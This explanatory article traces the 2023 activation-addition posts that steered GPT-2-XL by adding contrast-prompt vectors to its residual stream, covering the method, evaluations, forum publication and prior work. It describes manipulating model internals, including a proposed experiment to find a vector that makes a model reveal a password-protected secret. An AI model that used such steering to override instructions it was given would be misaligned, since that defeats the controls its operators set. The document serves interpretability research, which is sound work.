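# The 2023 activation addition posts and how they entered the research literature on steering language models

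## Activations, steering vectors and the two places where this research was published

Activation engineering techniques steer a language model by changing the numbers it computes internally as it runs. A well-known early example comes from a post that five researchers published in May 2023 on two linked forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They gave GPT-2-XL, a model OpenAI had released in 2019, the opening words "I hate you because", and it continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." When they ran it on the same words and added a vector they called "Love" to its internal state, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." They chose this pair as the best of thirty tries and said so in a footnote. Researchers now cite the work beside academic papers from the same year, although it first appeared on forums where posts are not refereed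 and their text can change. This history also matters to a dispute, which began in the post's comments, over how much of the method was new.

### What happens in a forward pass

GPT-2-XL is a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually attaches the preceding space to a word, so " weddings" with a space in front is a single token, while "Weddings" without one is three (W, edd, ings). This matters for steering because every token has its own position in the model, and anyone combining two texts inside the model has to decide which positions go together. The prompt "I love dogs" takes up four positions, one for each word and one for a special marker at the start.

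At each position the model keeps a running vector of 1,600 numbers, the residual stream. The stream begins as a vector that stands for the token and its place in the text, and it then goes through 48 layers in order. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and a small network after it, usually abbreviated MLP, transforms each position separately. Neither part overwrites the stream. Each takes a rescaled copy, computes something from the copy and adds the result back in. If *x* is the stream at one position, a layer performs two steps:

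*x* ← *x* + attention(norm(*x*))

*x* ← *x* + MLP(norm(*x*))

Here "norm" is the rescaling, and the attention term also draws on the streams at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass for the next.

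An activation is a vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position while it processes an input. For example, the residual stream at the word "love" just before layer 6 is an activation. The model's weights, by contrast, are about 1.5 billion numbers that are fixed by training and stay the same for every input. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so an activation doesn't depend on any later text. The activations at the starting marker are therefore identical for every prompt.

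### Changing weights, prompts or activations

The usual way to change a model's behaviour permanently is finetuning, which means further training on chosen examples. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the wanted output more probable, and it can alter every weight in the model. Prompting puts the request into the text and leaves the weights unchanged. It takes almost no effort to try, but it uses up some of the limited amount of text that the model can process at once, and it comes in whole tokens, so a word can't be included at partial strength.

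To edit activations, a researcher interrupts the forward pass at a chosen layer, changes the numbers in the residual stream, and lets the pass finish. The weights and the prompt stay the same, so the next run is unaffected unless the edit is repeated. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), the latest version of the paper that grew out of the May post, defines activation engineering as "the inference-time modification of activations in order to control (or steer) model outputs". Inference here means using a finished model, as opposed to training it. The definition also covers edits other than addition, such as switching off the output of an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer.

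A steering vector is the additive case. It is a vector *v* that someone adds to the model's activations at run time, so that an activation *h* becomes

*h* + *c* · *v*

The number *c* is the injection coefficient, and the layer where the addition happens is the injection layer. When *c* is zero, the model behaves as usual. Raising *c* strengthens the push by any chosen amount, which a prompt does not allow. A negative *c* pushes in the opposite direction, but one has to test whether the output then shows the opposite property.

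It is not obvious that this should work, because nobody trained GPT-2-XL to handle a vector added in the middle of its computation, and the later layers might have turned the sum into gibberish. One possible explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent many properties, such as sentiment, as directions in activation space. Moving the activations along such a direction would then change that property and leave most others in place. Successful steering is evidence for some version of this hypothesis, but it does not show what the direction represents inside the model. The May post warned that GPT-2-XL might contain no "wedding" direction, even though adding a certain vector reliably produced text that seemed to human readers to be more about weddings.

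Researchers can find *v* with an optimisation procedure or by averaging the activations over many labelled examples. The May post instead used a contrast pair, two prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the activations of one from those of the other. Much of the later argument about novelty concerns this choice of method.

Steering and prompting also overlap. If the residual stream starts out as all zeros and someone adds a prompt's starting vectors to it before the first layer, with a coefficient of 1, the result is exactly an ordinary run on that prompt. The group noted that adding activations generalises prompting in this sense, but cautioned against reading most of their steering vectors as disguised prompts.

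### Forum posts, preprints and reviewed papers

LessWrong is a community site about reasoning and decision-making that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. It has long hosted a lot of writing on AI. In 2018 the team behind it launched the Alignment Forum for research on keeping powerful AI systems in line with human values. The two sites share a database, so posts on the Alignment Forum also appear on LessWrong.

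The maintainers explained the reasoning behind the newer site in its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, which they revised in 2021. They wrote that journals and conferences might have been the best option in the past, but that a well-designed forum with immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality" now held more promise for a young field. They called this rating "peer review", and the quotation marks are theirs. In practice, users vote on posts, and votes from users with higher standing on the site count for more. LessWrong asks its users to upvote a post when they want to see more like it, which is a looser standard than a referee's test of whether the work is correct and new.

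The Alignment Forum controls who can post more than it vets individual posts. According to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, between 50 and 100 members could post without any review and promote other people's posts to the forum. Working professionally on alignment was not enough to become a member. Everyone else has to submit their posts for approval. According to the notice they see after submitting, *AF Non Member Submission Success*, a decision will come within three days. In the meantime, the post is already public on LessWrong, where anyone can read it and users can comment. Three days can be enough to decide whether a post suits the forum, but it leaves little time to check experiments.

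Most of the scrutiny comes from people who read drafts and people who comment after publication. Authors often circulate drafts before publishing. In the May 2023 post, the group thanks nineteen people for feedback and thoughts, including the established researchers Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, and thanks another person for independently validating the experimental settings. After publication, readers discuss a post publicly in the comments below it, and the authors reply. Because the group had released its code, some readers ran their own experiments and reported them in the comments, which is more than most conference reviewers do. One reader posted a short program for a kind of steering that the group had spent about an hour trying to find without success, and a member of the group then tried the idea on the larger model. But nobody assigns these readers, so a post that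 attracts no interest is not examined.

LessWrong's moderators also "curate" about three posts a week, which they feature on the site and send to a mailing list (more than 30,000 subscribers by January 2025). A moderator curated the May post and said in the same comment that they were very uncertain how useful the technique would be. Curation is a recommendation to read a post and isn't equivalent to acceptance by a journal.

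Authors can edit a forum post at any time, which makes it an awkward source for a historian of the method. Only some changes to the May post are dated. In June 2023 the group added a note that they no longer used the technique's earlier name, "algebraic value editing", and the copy on Turner's own website has a paragraph from December 2024 about a later finding. The note at the top of the forum copy refers readers to the paper under its earlier title, while the note on Turner's copy gives the later one. LessWrong stores revisions, but an ordinary link leads to the current text, so a comment can object to wording that no longer appears there.

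A preprint is a paper that its authors make public without waiting for peer review. Machine learning preprints usually appear on arXiv, a repository run by Cornell University. Its moderators check that a submission is scholarly and fits the subject area, but they do not referee it. Each version has a number and a date, and earlier versions stay readable after the authors replace them, so anyone can check what a paper claimed on a given day.

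Conference papers are peer reviewed, and in machine learning they carry roughly the weight that journal articles do in other sciences. Authors submit by a deadline, and typically three or more reviewers read and score each paper. The authors answer the criticisms, and a more senior reviewer recommends acceptance or rejection. The process takes some months. Reviewers commonly ask for comparisons with competing methods, which a forum author is free to leave out. Acceptance means that a few specialists found the work sound and original enough to publish, though they have seldom rerun the experiments.

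*Steering Language Models Without Optimisation*, by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), appeared in more than one of these channels. Gavin Leech, who joined the project for the paper, keeps a public record of it with links to the original post, a forum summary, the arXiv preprint and a submission to ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. The submission doesn't show that ICLR accepted the paper. A citation to "Turner et al. 2023" may refer to the post or to any version of the preprint.

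Academic papers normally contain a related-work section, which names the closest earlier research and explains how the new work differs. Much of the later dispute is about one such section. The section credits earlier work and lets readers learn quickly whether the idea is new, new only in its application, or already known under another name. Reviewers check the same thing and can insist on changes if an important comparison is missing or appears only in a footnote. On a forum the section is optional, and only commenters can press for improvements. The May post included a related-work section in an appendix.

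### The group behind the post

Alex Turner led the project and had the idea for activation additions. Monte MacDiarmid wrote code and produced the quantitative results. David Udell, the technical writer, wrote much of the text and generated the sample completions, while Lisa Thiergart studied the effect of adding the vector at different positions in the prompt. Ulisse Mini managed the computing infrastructure and ran experiments on a larger model, but these were not included in the post. The Long-Term Future Fund, which finances work on risks to humanity's future, supported them with a grant.

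None of the five gave a university affiliation when the work became a paper. The latest version lists Turner and Udell as independent researchers, Thiergart at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that works on AI risk), Mini at the training programme MATS and MacDiarmid at the AI company Anthropic. Leech, of the University of Bristol, and Juan J. Vazquez, of Arb Research, joined as co-authors for the paper.

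The five called themselves the shard theory model internals team. Shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope had developed largely on LessWrong, holds that an agent trained with rewards (reinforcement learning) has a collection of smaller motivations, or shards, rather than one overarching goal, and that circumstances determine which shards are active. If so, the agent's current goal is part of how it represents its present situation, and should be encoded in its activations. Someone could then change the goal by editing the activations, without retraining the agent. The group had tried this earlier in 2023 on a small network that solved mazes. Turner hoped the same would hold for language models, but he and his colleagues allowed that their vectors might change little besides a text's style.

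## How the May 2023 post steered GPT-2-XL, and how well it worked

### The maze experiments of early 2023

Before they worked on language models, Turner and his team tried adding and subtracting activations in a network that moves a simulated mouse through a maze. Langosco and colleagues had trained this network and fourteen similar ones to find a piece of cheese. The network had about 3.5 million parameters, received the whole maze as a small colour image, and kept no memory from one step to the next. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. After training, when the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

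The team described their first steering vector in a forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. They made two images of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without, and left the mouse at its starting square in both. They ran the network on each image, recorded the 32,768 activations at a point about halfway through the network, and subtracted the no-cheese activations from the cheese activations to get what they called the "cheese vector". If a network had only two activations there, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, its cheese vector would be (1, 1). At every later step in the maze, the team subtracted the vector from the network's activations and let the computation finish.

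While the mouse is at its starting square, subtracting the vector just replaces the cheese activations with the no-cheese ones. At any other square the network receives a different image, so the subtraction was not guaranteed to work there, but it did. At the fork where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the top right, subtracting the vector cut the median probability of turning towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03 across a hundred mazes. A random vector of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so general disruption does not explain the effect.

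Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing, though it should have made the mouse seek cheese more often if the vector represented a desire for cheese. A vector from one maze also usually failed in another, unless the cheese was in the same place or very near it. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that the vector represents the presence of cheese at a particular spot. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese from the network, while adding it would only repeat information the network already had. This explanation fits most of the results, although the steered network did not always behave as it did in a maze without cheese.

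A colleague objected that if the idea was sound, there should be more than one such vector. Turner had looked for others in January and failed, but he now gave himself a day to try again, and his first attempt worked. He took an ordinary maze and a copy with a path to the top-right corner, and computed the difference in activations at the same halfway point. When he added this "top-right vector", the mouse went to the corner in mazes where it had stopped short before. Adding half the vector had only a small effect, while adding five times the vector often did little more than adding it once. At twenty times, the mouse's choices broke down. Subtracting the vector did not keep the mouse away from the corner, and Turner could not explain why.

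The top-right vector worked much better in other mazes than the cheese vector did. When Turner applied the two together, their effects were roughly additive. He then tested the cheese vector technique on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, and it worked on essentially all of those that ever took detours to reach cheese.

The team called the technique "algebraic value editing" and conjectured that it could also deeply change a language model. They proposed running the model on prompts that lead to nice and not-nice answers, taking the difference in activations as a "niceness vector", and adding it to later runs. Turner first put the chance that the technique could quickly modify a language model's values at 60 per cent, lowered it to 35 on 4 March 2023 after other vectors had failed in the maze, and had raised it to 65 by 9 March. On his website he later called the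 conjecture his most successful prediction ever. The evidence at the time was thin, because cheese is the one conspicuous object in the maze, and the team acknowledged that they might have found a neat trick that works only in such settings.

A reader of the May post objected to the name, finding it pretentious to speak of editing a model's values when "we don't even know what values are". One of the group replied that they had phased the name out for that reason and that only the code repository and some prediction markets still used it. In October, the maze work became a preprint, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023).

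### The procedure for GPT-2-XL

Maze images all have the same size, but prompts differ in length, so the group had to decide which positions to subtract from each other and where to add the result. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose two contrasting prompts, an injection layer and an injection coefficient *c*.
2. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
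3. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream at every position just before the chosen layer.
4. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position, and multiply by *c*.
5. Start a run on a new prompt and pause just before the same layer.
6. Add the scaled differences to the front of the new prompt, so that the first difference goes to the first position, the next one to the second, and so on. Then let the run continue.

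If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the recorded activations at position *i* for the two prompts, and *h*ᵢ is the residual stream at position *i* of the new run, the last step is

*h*ᵢ ← *h*ᵢ + *c* · (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

for every position that the padded prompts cover. The addition reaches later positions only indirectly, when their attention heads read from the altered ones.

The opening pair, "Love" and "Hate", shows why padding matters. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "Love" whole but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate". Without padding, the group would have subtracted the activations at "ate" without adding anything from the "Love" prompt at that position. They got better results by padding "Love" with a space. The two prompts have identical activations at the starting marker, so the difference there is always zero.

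To illustrate the arithmetic, the group pretended that each residual stream contained one number instead of 1,600. They used a single prompt, " wedding", and left out the subtraction. The values recorded for this prompt just before layer 6 were −10 at the starting marker and +36 at " wedding". They then steered the prompt "I love dogs". In their diagrams, its streams at that layer were −10 at the starting marker, 20 at "I", 35 at "love" and 5 at "dogs".

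| Position | Before the addition | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting marker | −10 | −10 − 10 = −20 | −10 − 20 = −30 |
| "I" | 20 | 20 + 36 = 56 | 20 + 72 = 92 |
| "love" | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| "dogs" | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The wedding activations are added to those for "I" because both are in the second position of their prompts. One reader asked why the group also added the activations from the starting marker, which contains nothing about weddings. With a pair of prompts, these activations cancel out. Another reader was surprised that the method worked even though the words in the two texts did not line up.

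The group also tried adding the vector at later positions in the prompt. They used " wedding" minus a space before layer 6, with coefficient 1, on the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", and counted wedding-related words in 100 completions for each placement. Completions averaged 0.70 such words with the vector at the front, 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end, but adding it at the end made the text incoherent. The model predicts the next word directly from the last position of the prompt, and with a stronger version of the vector there, the likeliest words after "said" included "party", "ceremony", "dress" and "photographer". A commenter noticed that these are good continuations of "wedding", as though that word had replaced "said". When the vector is added at the front, the model can recover over the rest of the prompt.

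### Whether the second prompt is necessary

The group recommended pairs of prompts because, in their experience, pairs did less damage to the model's abilities. When they added "Love" on its own before layer 6 with a coefficient of +10, the completions were not very loving. Subtracting the activations of a space also helped, so the second prompt did not have to be an opposite. One plausible reason is that activations at a given layer share a large component, whatever the text. Multiplying the "Love" activations by ten also multiplies this shared component, which can push the residual stream far outside the range that later layers normally receive. Subtracting another prompt's activations removes most of the shared component.

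A commenter asked for evidence that pairing prompts works better, then compared completions made with 5 × "Love" and with 5 × ("Love" − "Hate") without knowing which was which. They judged the unpaired version more loving 15 times and the paired version 12 times. They judged each version more coherent 13 times, and several comparisons were ties. One of the group replied that their preference for pairs came from early tests, probably with other prompts, and that they had no experiment to cite.

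A split of 15 to 12 could easily happen by chance, so the trial shows no advantage for either version. The trial also used a coefficient of 5, while the group's failed example used 10, and the common component should do more harm as the coefficient grows. The group's advice may therefore be right for strong steering, but the post supports it with little more than one failed example.

### The examples and how the group selected them

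Most of the post's examples pair an ordinary continuation with a steered one. These are some that the group counted as successes:

| Steering vector | Layer | Coefficient | Prompt | Steered continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Love" − "Hate" | 6 | +5 | "I hate you because" | "you're a wonderful person" |
| "Anger" − "Calm" | 20 | +10 | "I think you're" | An insult in all three samples |
| "Bush did 9/11 because" − a space | 23 | +1 | "Barack Obama was born in" | "a secret CIA prison" |
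| "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" − "The Eiffel Tower is in France" | 24 | +10 | "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to" | The Vatican, Florence and the French Quarter of New Orleans |
| "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" − "I talk about people getting hurt" | 15 | +4 | A rock flies towards a child | "the rock was never talked about" |

The group used later layers when they wanted more "conceptual" changes, such as conspiracy theories. The steering worked, but often crudely. All three Eiffel Tower samples send the crowds somewhere other than Paris, but only one sends them to Rome, or at least to the Vatican. The vector about people getting hurt was supposed to make the model avoid the subject, but the phrase "never talked about" appeared in the story instead. This suggests the vectors were better at steering the model toward a prompt's topic than at making it do what the prompt describes.

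The group disclosed how they selected the completions they showed. For most examples, they generated three and showed the best. For the opening example, they generated thirty because they wanted a striking change of sentiment without profanity; they thought three would have been enough if they had allowed swearing. They fixed the random seed and sampling settings for all their results and released a notebook that reproduces the full results.

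Selection of this kind can make an unreliable method look reliable. If a vector steers half of all completions successfully, the best of three independent samples will succeed about 88 per cent of the time. With thirty samples, a vector that works one time in ten will produce at least one success about 96 per cent of the time. The examples therefore show that the method can work, but not how often. The vectors were also selected. Small variations on the Eiffel Tower prompts worked much less well, and the group did not know why. Replacing "Anger" and "Calm" with " anger" and "calm" removed most of the effect, even though the new vector was similar in size.

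### Why some enormous coefficients work

With a coefficient of 1, the "Anger" − "Calm" vector was about as large as the residual stream to which the group added it. At +10, the vector made up roughly ten elevenths of the next layer's input at the steered positions. The group were surprised that the model still produced coherent text. They then raised the coefficient to +2,000 on a prompt about a dead dog and a refused pay rise, and the model still continued in reasonable English.

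This happens because the rescaling step, LayerNorm, brings every copy of the stream to a standard length, which for 1,600 numbers is √1,600 = 40 (a learned adjustment follows). As *c* grows, norm(*h* + *c* · *v*) approaches norm(*v*). Once *c* · *v* is much larger than *h*, making it twenty times larger barely changes what the next layer receives.

A member of the group traced what happens afterwards. At the steered positions, the later layers add outputs that are tiny compared with the vector, so the content of the stream there hardly changes. Attention passes on information only from a rescaled copy of the stream, so the other positions receive a signal of normal size and continue to work.

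This does not explain why a coefficient of +100 ruined a different example. The group used "I talk about weddings constantly " minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly" before layer 20, and the model produced broken sentences about weddings. They wrote that they did not know why. A commenter guessed that the two sentences are so similar in meaning that their difference is something unnatural. The number of positions may matter more. "Anger" and "Calm" take up two tokens each, so their vector overwrites only a small part of a long prompt. The wedding sentences cover about seven positions, and the prompt, "I went up to my friend and said", has only eight words, so almost nothing would remain for the model to continue.

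### Tests with probabilities and perplexity

Amusing completions are weak evidence, so the group also measured the model's predictions. They began with one prompt, "I'm excited because I'm going to a". Before layer 16, they added the activations for " weddings" minus those for a space, with coefficient 1. The probability of " wedding" as the next word rose more than tenfold, making it the most likely continuation. "Game", "show" and "movie" became less likely, while the probabilities of neutral words such as "great" and "new" barely changed.

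They summarised the total change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. It is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of *p* · log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the steered probability and *q* the ordinary one. The token " wedding" contributed 0.781, and the next largest contribution, 0.024, came from " br", the beginning of "bridal". The vector therefore did almost exactly what its name suggests, at least on a prompt that already suggested a wedding.

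The next test measured perplexity on whole sentences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log *p* per token, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The group asked GPT-4 to summarise recent trends in the wedding industry and, separately, in shipping. They split the summaries into sentences and ran each one through GPT-2-XL with and without the " weddings" vector, repeating this for each of the 48 layers. They then divided the steered perplexity by the ordinary one, so a ratio below 1 means the vector improved prediction.

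- Before the very first layer, the vector did not help with wedding sentences. At every other layer it lowered their perplexity.
- Before about layer 9, it also made the shipping sentences considerably harder to predict, which suggests that the model had begun to expect weddings everywhere.
- From layer 10 to layer 17, it improved prediction of wedding sentences and left the shipping sentences unchanged.
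- In the last layers, its effect faded.

A Wikipedia text about Macedonia and a recipe for vegan banana bread gave curves of the same shape as the shipping text. When the group varied the coefficient at layer 16, the benefit grew until the coefficient reached about +3, after which the model's abilities began to decline. Several of their examples had used larger coefficients, and they conceded that some had probably degraded the model.

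The group measured sentences one at a time, which made the test stricter because a long text would have diluted any damage near the front. But they made it more lenient by leaving out the first two positions, even though the vector directly alters the second of them. They argued that nobody generates text from that position in practice. That is reasonable for judging the usable output, but it means the ratios exclude the position where the model's predictions are strangest.

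They also tried a less tidy corpus of about 10,000 Yelp reviews of one Las Vegas buffet restaurant. They sampled 100 negative, 100 neutral and 100 positive reviews, split them into sentences, and added the vector for " worst" minus a space. Across nearly all layers, perplexity fell most for negative reviews, less for neutral and least for positive. The best layers were 6 to 18, much as before. But the effect was small. At coefficient 1, perplexity on negative reviews fell by about 4 per cent at most. After layer 4, the vector made even positive reviews easier to predict, so it seems to have pushed the model towards restaurant reviews in general as well as towards complaints. That is less precise than the wedding result, but because perplexity fell, there is no sign that the vector damaged the model.

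### Whether the vector works like an extra word

The group tested whether adding a "weddings" vector has the same effect as inserting the word "weddings" into the text, which would make activation addition just an elaborate way of prompting. They compared two versions of each sentence. The first began with the token " weddings". The second began with a space, and they added the vector at that space's position at layer 16 with coefficient 1, so both versions had one extra token.

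| | Activation addition | Word placed in front |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity ratio on wedding sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Perplexity ratio on unrelated sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

On wedding sentences, the vector and the extra word did almost equally well. On unrelated sentences, the extra word raised perplexity by 13 per cent, while the vector left it practically unchanged. This is good evidence that the two methods act differently, but not that steering beats prompting, because nobody would prompt a model with a single noun. The group made this point themselves and suggested that a real prompt might be "In the following text, talk about weddings a lot," but they did not test it. They had also already found, on the same sentences, that layers 10 to 17 worked best, so the vector was tested at a favourable setting.

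The group also tested how much of the vector's effect comes from the words themselves and how much from the model's processing of them. They took the "Anger" − "Calm" difference from the start of the network, where it reflects little more than which tokens were used, and added ten times this difference at layer 20. The completions were no angrier than usual. When they took the difference just before layer 2 instead, some completions became angry and others stayed friendly.

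Vectors from different layers also differ in size, which complicates the comparison. According to *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a related forum post, the residual stream in GPT-2-XL grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer and so a little more than doubles between layers 2 and 20. A vector from an early layer is therefore too small for a later one. When the group magnified the layer-2 vector by about 2.9 to match the size of the layer-20 vector, it worked better, but still not as well as the layer-20 vector. They concluded that the layers in between add something useful to the vector besides size. The rescaled comparison supports this conclusion far better than the one with the raw word vectors, which could have failed because they were too small.

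They also tested whether a random vector of the same size would have an effect. They scaled a vector of random numbers to the size of the "Anger" − "Calm" vector at coefficient 1 and added it at the same place. As far as they could tell, this did not change the character of the completions. At ten times that size, the text shifted somewhat (Shrek became female) but remained about as coherent as before. On dozens of prompts, the anger vector changed the next-word probabilities less than the random vector did, yet only the anger vector made the text angry. So GPT-2-XL stays coherent under a good deal of noise, and a vector's effect on it depends on the vector's direction. The maze network, by contrast, had become incoherent when the team added random numbers to it.

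On most of the six prompts the group tried, wedding words became more frequent fairly gradually as they added more of the vector's 1,600 numbers. Turner had thought it 75 per cent likely that a vector would stop working if he added only part of it, such as the first 800 numbers. On the prompt about the friend, the first 70 per cent of the numbers produced more wedding words than the complete vector. A commenter suggested that the full vector overshoots and proposed varying the coefficient at the same time. The group offered a speculative explanation for the gradual rise but admitted that it did not account for the peak.

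### What failed

The group found no vector that made the model write in French. When they subtracted "My name is " from "Je m'appelle", the model wrote that "the 'appelle' is a mare". The reader who later succeeded built sentences that begin in English and switch to French at various points, and their program made 56 separate additions to the smaller GPT-2 model. When one of the group tried these additions on GPT-2-XL, layer 6 gave garbled text with a few French words, layer 16 a noticeable tendency towards French, and layer 20 a quick switch to something resembling French. Neither model could write coherent French even without steering. Together, the additions were also so large that they probably overwrote most of the original content at the positions where they were applied, and halving them removed the effect.

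Instructions with a condition failed as well. The group added a vector for "Whenever I say the word goose I follow it with the special phrase AAAAHHHH" minus "I can say goose " before layer 10, with a coefficient of +7. In a passage about the birds of New York's parks, the model broke into disconnected fragments about dying. The group could get the model to mention things from a steering prompt but not to follow a rule. Combining vectors sometimes worked. Together, a "Love" − "Hate" vector at layer 6 and a wedding vector at layer 15 made completions of one prompt more loving and completions of another more about weddings, but the group described its tests of combinations as brief.

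### What the post did not test

Above all, the post lacks a comparison with other ways of steering a model. The group argued that activation addition is faster and takes less computing than finetuning, and that it allows finer control than prompting. Running two short prompts does take less computing than training a model. But the group did not compare its results on weddings with those from a finetuned GPT-2-XL, a sensible prompt, or an optimised vector. The post therefore does not show whether the method was better than the alternatives at anything except convenience.

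The post also did not report how often steering succeeds. For most of the vectors, it showed only a few selected completions. The group said that they had also collected blind human ratings, ChatGPT ratings and counts of topic words, and that all of these agreed with their conclusions, but they presented probabilities instead. The claim that steering preserves the model's abilities rests mainly on perplexity, much of it measured on a few dozen sentences written by GPT-4. The group noted that such text is unlike GPT-2's training data, and that lowering perplexity on the training data itself would have been more surprising.

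GPT-2-XL was also four years old and small for 2023, and it often wrote nonsense even without steering. In the comments, one of the group said that the technique worked about as well, or perhaps slightly better, on Vicuna-13B, a chat model with 13 billion parameters, and that GPT-J-6B was harder to steer. Turner and colleagues first ran benchmark tests on larger models in the paper.

The group also didn't test its hope that vectors could change a model's goals as well as its subject matter. Tristan Hume, who gave them feedback, had proposed an experiment that could have tested this. Researchers would instruct a capable model to keep a secret unless it received a password, check that it did so, and then look for an "I can't keep secrets" vector that made it reveal the secret in many different situations. Turner thought there was a 65 per cent chance that a competent team could manage this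 within eight months.

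## Earlier work on adding vectors, and what the post claimed was new

Near the top of the May post, the group acknowledged that other researchers had already steered language models by adding activation vectors to the residual stream, but wrote that "we are the first to do so without using machine optimization" to find the vectors. One of the five later copied this passage into the comments, with the same wording as the current text.

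Machine optimisation here mainly means gradient descent, in which software starts from arbitrary numbers, computes how a small change in each would affect some measure of error, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this many times. Activation addition skips this procedure, so anyone with an idea for a new vector can try it immediately. The group saw this as a main benefit.

Refuting the claim would require an earlier case in which somebody found a vector without optimisation, added it to a language model's residual stream and so changed what the model wrote. The term "activation vectors" could mean any vector added to activations, or only vectors of activations recorded during a run. The choice between these meanings determines whether one of the earlier cases refutes the claim.

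### Arithmetic with words and faces

Mikolov and colleagues made vector arithmetic famous in 2013 with word embeddings, which give every word a fixed vector. They trained simple networks to predict words from their context and found afterwards that

queen ≈ king + (woman − man)

The same arithmetic worked for capitals. Subtracting the vector for Spain from the vector for Madrid and adding the vector for France gives a vector close to the one for Paris. Nobody had designed the networks to do this. But the result is only used to pick a word from a list. The arithmetic does not steer anything, because no network uses the result in further computation.

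*It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) applies the idea to multilingual BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words in many languages. The method gives each language a single vector. To translate a word, it subtracts the source language's vector from the model's representation of the word, adds the target language's vector, and looks up the nearest words in the vocabulary. However, multilingual BERT does not generate text, and the translation comes from the lookup rather than from later layers processing the sum.

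In image models, the sum does go back into a network. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a picture into a latent vector and a decoder that turns a latent vector back into a picture. Larsen and colleagues (2015) found directions for visual attributes in this latent space. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, built on their work with CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling". He averaged the latent vectors of the smiling faces and subtracted the average for the other faces. Adding this "smile vector" to another face's latent vector made the decoded face smile, and subtracting it removed the smile. The method also worked in a generative adversarial network, which learns to make pictures by competing with a second network trained to tell them from real ones.

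Removing a smile with White's first smile vectors also made faces more masculine. In CelebA, about 40 per cent of the men are smiling, against 53 per cent of the women, so the average smiling face is more feminine. He corrected this by duplicating pictures until the two attributes were balanced. His vector for removing blur also brightened images, apparently because people were more likely to label dark pictures blurry. White therefore ignored the labels, blurred a large set of pictures with a software filter, encoded the originals and the blurred copies, and subtracted one average from the other. The new vector removed blur without brightening the picture. The two sets differed only in blur, and the same principle is behind contrast pairs and the maze images with and without cheese.

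The May group distinguished its work from White's partly by saying that he averaged over many examples while they used one pair of prompts, but White used single pairs too. For his visual analogies, he took three faces, A, B and C, and decoded B + C − A, which is C plus the change from A to B. With a coefficient of 1, activation addition performs the same sum on activations from three runs of GPT-2-XL. For one set of visual analogies, White used the first three pictures in his validation set to show that he had not hand-picked them.

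The stronger distinction is that a decoder is trained to turn latent vectors into pictures, which makes its latent space an obvious place to intervene, while GPT-2-XL had no comparable training. Upchurch and colleagues (2016) came closer to the GPT-2-XL case with "deep feature interpolation". Their method used the internal features of ordinary pretrained image networks to make a face look older or add glasses, without training any network for the purpose.

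In 2017, Gabriel Goh looked for directions in both text and image models. He derived them automatically with a relative of singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a large table of numbers into a few main patterns. A "count" direction controlled whether a generated sentence described one airplane or a group of them. Goh's method solves an optimisation problem, though an efficient one, so it does not conflict with the post's claim of novelty. He could not explain why networks have such structure, and the May group quoted him at length because they could not explain it either.

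### Steering language models with optimised vectors

Dathathri and colleagues (2019) steered GPT-2 by changing its activations, a method they called Plug and Play Language Models. A scoring model, which can be a small trained classifier or a list of words whose probability should rise, measures how well the text fits a desired attribute. While GPT-2 generates text, the software computes which changes to its stored activations would raise the score, and makes them. These activations are the key and value vectors that attention heads use to retrieve information from earlier positions. The method doesn't produce a reusable vector, because the software computes new changes as the text grows.

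The group named a paper from 2022 as the most closely related work. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, already used the term "steering vector". They worked with the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers at each position, and asked whether a single added vector could make it write a chosen sentence from nothing but a starting marker. For a sentence with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, they looked for the vector *z* that maximises

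log *p*(*x*₁ | *z*) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁, *z*) + … + log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *z*)

This is the log probability of the whole sentence when *z* is present. They started with random numbers for *z* and improved them by gradient descent, while the model's weights stayed fixed.

They tried this on 64 sentences each from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia, and compared the model's output with the original by BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that goes up to 100. The place of the addition mattered a great deal:

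| Where they added the vector | Positions | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| At the embedding, before the first layer | All | 34.0 |
| Layer 6, after attention | All | 100.0 |
| Layer 6, after attention | First only | 99.8 |
| Just before the output | All | 6.7 |

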